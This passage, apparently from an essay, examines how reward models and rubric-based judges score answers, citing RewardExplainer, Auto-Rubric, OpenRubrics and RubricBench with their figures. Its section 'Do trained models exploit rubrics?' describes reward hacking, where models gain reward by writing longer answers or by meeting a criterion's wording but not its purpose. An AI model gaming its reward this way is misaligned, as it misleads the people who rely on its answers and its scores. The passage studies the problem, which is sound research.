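A researcher can separate the effects of accuracy and length on a score by changing one and keeping the other fixed. *RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses edits of this kind to test explanations. A language model proposes a reason why one answer scored higher than another. An editing model then adds the relevant feature to the lower-scoring answer and removes it from the higher-scoring one, changing as little else as possible. The reason passes if adding the feature raises the score and removing it lowers the score.

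In one case, the task was to solve 2v − 24 + 26 = 0, whose solution is v = −1. One answer gave v = 24 with worked steps and scored 4.81. The other gave v = 4 without steps and scored 2.39. Both are wrong, but by the Bradley–Terry formula the difference in scores corresponds to a 92% preference for the first. The proposed reason for this preference was the worked steps. Removing them lowered the first answer's score by 3.59, which put it below the other answer. Adding steps to the other answer raised its score by 1.31, a little over half of the original difference. The proposed reason is therefore well supported, and it reveals a fault in the reward model, which gave a large bonus to incorrect working.

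Even after He and colleagues trained their explaining models on the results of such tests, only 38–48% of the models' reasons passed both ways across three reward models. GPT-4o, without this training, managed 35–38%. If each edit were equally likely to raise or lower a score, 25% would pass by chance. Yet 82–92% of the trained models' reasons correctly indicated which answer the reward model had preferred, so most would have looked right to someone who checked only that.

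The edits are also imperfect experiments, because they can change more than the intended feature. Another request asked why cattle can fly, and the proposed reason was that the better answer responded directly before giving any context. To add this feature, the editing model put "No—cattle cannot fly" at the start of an answer that had implied that cattle have wings. The score rose by 2.73 points, but the edit had also made the answer more accurate. The reverse edit only moved the correct statement to a later sentence, which lowered the score by 1.31 points. This is probably a better measure of the effect of directness.

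How faithful an explanation must be depends on its purpose. A rubric with 76% agreement can give developers useful leads to investigate. But the European Court of Justice required an account of the principles "actually applied" to one customer, and an average over other cases cannot establish which principles those were. Editing the answer in question comes closer, because it shows whether the stated feature affected that answer's score and by how much.

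He and colleagues also used their explanations to improve the reward models. They identified six suspicious features, such as padding and needlessly formal language, added them to answers that people had rejected, and trained the reward models to keep preferring the other answer. On a benchmark of such tricks, the three reward models improved by 7.6, 8.5 and 1.0 points. Training on the same amount of ordinary data improved them by 4.6, 6.0 and 0.6 points, so more than half of each improvement may have come from the extra data. One reward model also became slightly worse at resisting flattery. Unlike Alice, who knows what will happen if she moves quality above cost in her list, developers who find a bad reason in a reward model have to retrain it and test the result.

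### Rubrics in place of the score

Developers could avoid some of these problems by using a rubric instead of a reward model. *From Implicit Weights to Explicit Rubrics* (Xie, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes a method for writing one, called Auto-Rubric. For each pair of answers, a language model writes criteria to explain why people preferred one, and a judge uses those criteria to compare the two. If the judge doesn't pick the answer people preferred, the language model revises the criteria. The program then selects criteria that differ in meaning, and stops when new ones add little. It stopped after 70 pairs, with about 60 criteria, which it grouped under five headings.

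The table gives average accuracy on four benchmarks of human preferences. The judge is Qwen3-8B, a fairly small language model.

| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Judge without a rubric | 81.8% |
| Judge with an expert-written prompt | 82.3% |
| Judge with Auto-Rubric | 84.6% |
| Reward model based on Qwen3-8B | 82.0% |
| Best reward model tested | 90.9% |

Xie and colleagues point out that the reward model based on Qwen3-8B needed 26 million pairs, about 370,000 times as many as the 70 Auto-Rubric used. But the judge scored 81.8% without a rubric, using what it had learned in its own training. The rubric drawn from the 70 pairs added 2.8 points, which left the judge more than six points behind the best reward model.

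In *OpenRubrics*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained one model to write rubrics for new requests and another to apply them. They first showed a language model better and worse answers to the same request and had it write two kinds of criteria. Hard rules come from the request itself, such as a length limit, and principles describe general qualities, such as originality. They kept a rubric only if a judge using it usually chose the better answers.

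This pair of models averaged 70.1% on a set of benchmarks, compared with 61.7% for the best earlier judge of similar size. The untrained version of the same model, which wrote and applied its own rubrics, scored 57.7%. Training changed both the rubrics and the judge, so these figures do not show how much of the gain came from the rubrics alone. For science and medicine, two existing reward models labelled which answers were better and worse, so the rubrics in those fields derive from the kind of score they are supposed to replace.

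Two other projects from 2025 get their criteria more directly. AutoRule, by Wang and Xiong, extracts rules from a language model's written reasoning, and *Rubrics as Rewards*, by Gunjal and colleagues, uses structured criteria as the reward in training. Xie and colleagues object that AutoRule does not verify its rules, which they say often leads to noise and repetition. Liu and colleagues make a similar complaint about rubrics that come only from prompting a language model, and cite *Rubrics as Rewards* as an example.

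### Who writes the criteria

The quality of the criteria greatly affects how often a judge agrees with people. *RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,147 pairs of answers with known human preferences. For each request, experts wrote a rubric, a short list of yes-or-no questions, without seeing the answers. Several judges then chose between the answers using no rubric, a rubric they had written themselves, or the experts' rubric. The table shows how often five of the judges chose the answer that people preferred.

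| Judge | No rubric | Own rubric | Human rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 40.2% | 46.7% | 73.4% |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 38.8% | 57.8% | 84.9% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 56.4% | 58.0% | 85.3% |
| GPT-5.1 | 51.5% | 54.6% | 82.9% |
| Gemini-3-Pro | 57.3% | 60.4% | 82.5% |

Most judges scored about 27 percentage points higher with human rubrics than with their own. The gap would presumably be smaller on ordinary requests, because Zhang and colleagues chose hard pairs, including many in which the worse answer was longer or looked more professional. That choice is also why some judges scored below 50%. Newer models may write better rubrics.

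Gemini-3-Flash scored about 57% however many rubrics it generated, but 75% with only two human criteria per request. With the same judge, Auto-Rubric scored 56.8% on these pairs, almost the same as using no rubric.

The model-written rubrics often missed important criteria. In one request, a user asked what the savings would be on "120000 for 30 year" without giving an interest rate. The human rubric required the answer to point out that the rate was missing and ask for it. The model's rubric covered the arithmetic instead, so the judge preferred an answer that assumed a rate of 3%. Across five methods, the generated rubrics contained only 26–54% of the human criteria, and more than half of their criteria matched none of the human ones.

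These results favour written reasons, provided that people write them. The judges could apply good criteria far better than they could find them.

### Do trained models exploit rubrics?

A language model trained on a reward may learn to raise the reward without giving better answers, for example by writing longer ones. Xie and colleagues and Liu and colleagues each trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on preferences labelled with their own rubrics. The table shows how often each trained model's answers beat those of a reference model on two benchmarks, before and after a correction for style or length.

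| Source of the training preferences | Arena-Hard | Corrected for style | AlpacaEval | Corrected for length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 51.3% | 42.8% | 33.5% | 36.2% |
| Skywork reward model | 55.1% | 50.3% | 44.8% | 41.5% |
| Auto-Rubric | 54.2% | 57.0% | 42.8% | 42.2% |
| OpenRubrics | 52.9% | 53.1% | 47.0% | 41.3% |

When Arena-Hard corrects for style, the Skywork-trained model loses 4.8 points, the original model loses 8.5, and Auto-Rubric gains 2.8. Xie and colleagues take the Skywork-trained model's loss as a sign that it wins by being wordy. But the original model loses more, so training on the reward model's preferences reduced this weakness.

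The model trained with OpenRubrics loses 5.7 points on AlpacaEval when the benchmark corrects for response length, compared with 3.3 points for the model trained with Skywork. Readable criteria evidently don't stop a model from scoring higher by writing longer answers.

Neither study tests exploitation very hard, because both trained the model on a fixed set of labelled pairs. In reinforcement learning, a model tries out answers and learns which ones the judge rewards, so it has more opportunity to find answers that satisfy the wording of a criterion but not its purpose. Liu and colleagues leave this kind of training to future work.

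### Is a rubric a logical model?

A rubric states reasons and sometimes priorities, as a logical model does. An example from Liu and colleagues shows how much of the ranking follows from these reasons and priorities.

The request is to describe a vivid and unique character, with strong imagery and creative language, in fewer than two paragraphs. Answer A is a single paragraph about a powerful woman with a deep voice and piercing eyes. Answer B describes a fierce young woman, then breaks off into a multiple-choice question and runs to several paragraphs. The rubric turns the request into three hard rules and adds five principles, such as originality and a consistent tone. The judge chose A because B breaks the paragraph rule. We can write this as a derivation:

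| Step | Basis |
|---|---|
| 1. An answer that meets every hard rule is better than one that breaks a hard rule. | stated priority |
| 2. B has more than one paragraph, so it breaks a hard rule. | counting |
| 3. A has only one paragraph. | counting |
| 4. A's character is vivid and unique. | the judge's verdict |
| 5. A's imagery is strong and its language creative. | the judge's verdict |
| 6. A is better than B. | follows from steps 1 to 5 |

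The last step is as valid as any derivation about Alice's houses, and anyone can check steps 2 and 3, but the derivation does not justify steps 4 and 5. Some readers would call piercing eyes a cliché. If the writer of B asks why they count as strong imagery, the judge can give a reason, but the writer cannot tell whether it influenced the verdict.

Suppose B also had only one paragraph and met every hard rule. The choice would then depend on the five principles, which the rubric does not rank or weight. The judge would have to assess originality and tone and decide how much each counts, and neither process is visible.

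A judge may not follow its own priorities. In one of Zhang and colleagues' cases, the rubric required a complete replacement for a piece of code. The judge noted that one answer failed this requirement but chose it because it explained the problem better. In another case, both answers met every criterion, and the judge broke the tie with a consideration outside the rubric. A logical model with the same criteria would have ruled out the incomplete code in the first case and reported a tie in the second.

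A rubric given to a judge in this way is therefore an input to a black box. Developers can make more of the process explicit by having the judge answer yes or no for each criterion and using an ordinary program to combine the verdicts with a lexicographic rule. The ranking then follows from the recorded verdicts, and a user who disputes a verdict can change it and see whether the ranking changes. This is a logical model whose facts come from a black box, like the treatment rule that took its risk estimate from a neural network. If the program adds up weights instead, it is a scoring model with a readable formula.

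ARGO's history suggests that an explicit rule for combining criteria could reduce accuracy. Its early rubrics for the experts' reward model contained overrides, such as a cap on the overall score of an answer with harmful instructions. Later ones assigned percentage weights, including 30% for fulfilling the task and 20% for accuracy. The final and most accurate rubrics dropped most of these rules and left the weighing to the judge. Sodhi and colleagues explain that the overrides were brittle and easy to misapply. But the judge applied them itself. A separate program would apply a cap correctly, so their result does not show how well the divided version would work.

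It is also uncertain whether editing a rubric reliably changes a language model trained with it. Sodhi and colleagues propose to test this by changing a criterion, training a model with the edited rubric, and checking whether the intended behaviour changed and whether any other behaviour did. For instance, they could delete the preference for a confident tone, then check whether the new model admits uncertainty more often and whether it starts refusing questions it could have answered.
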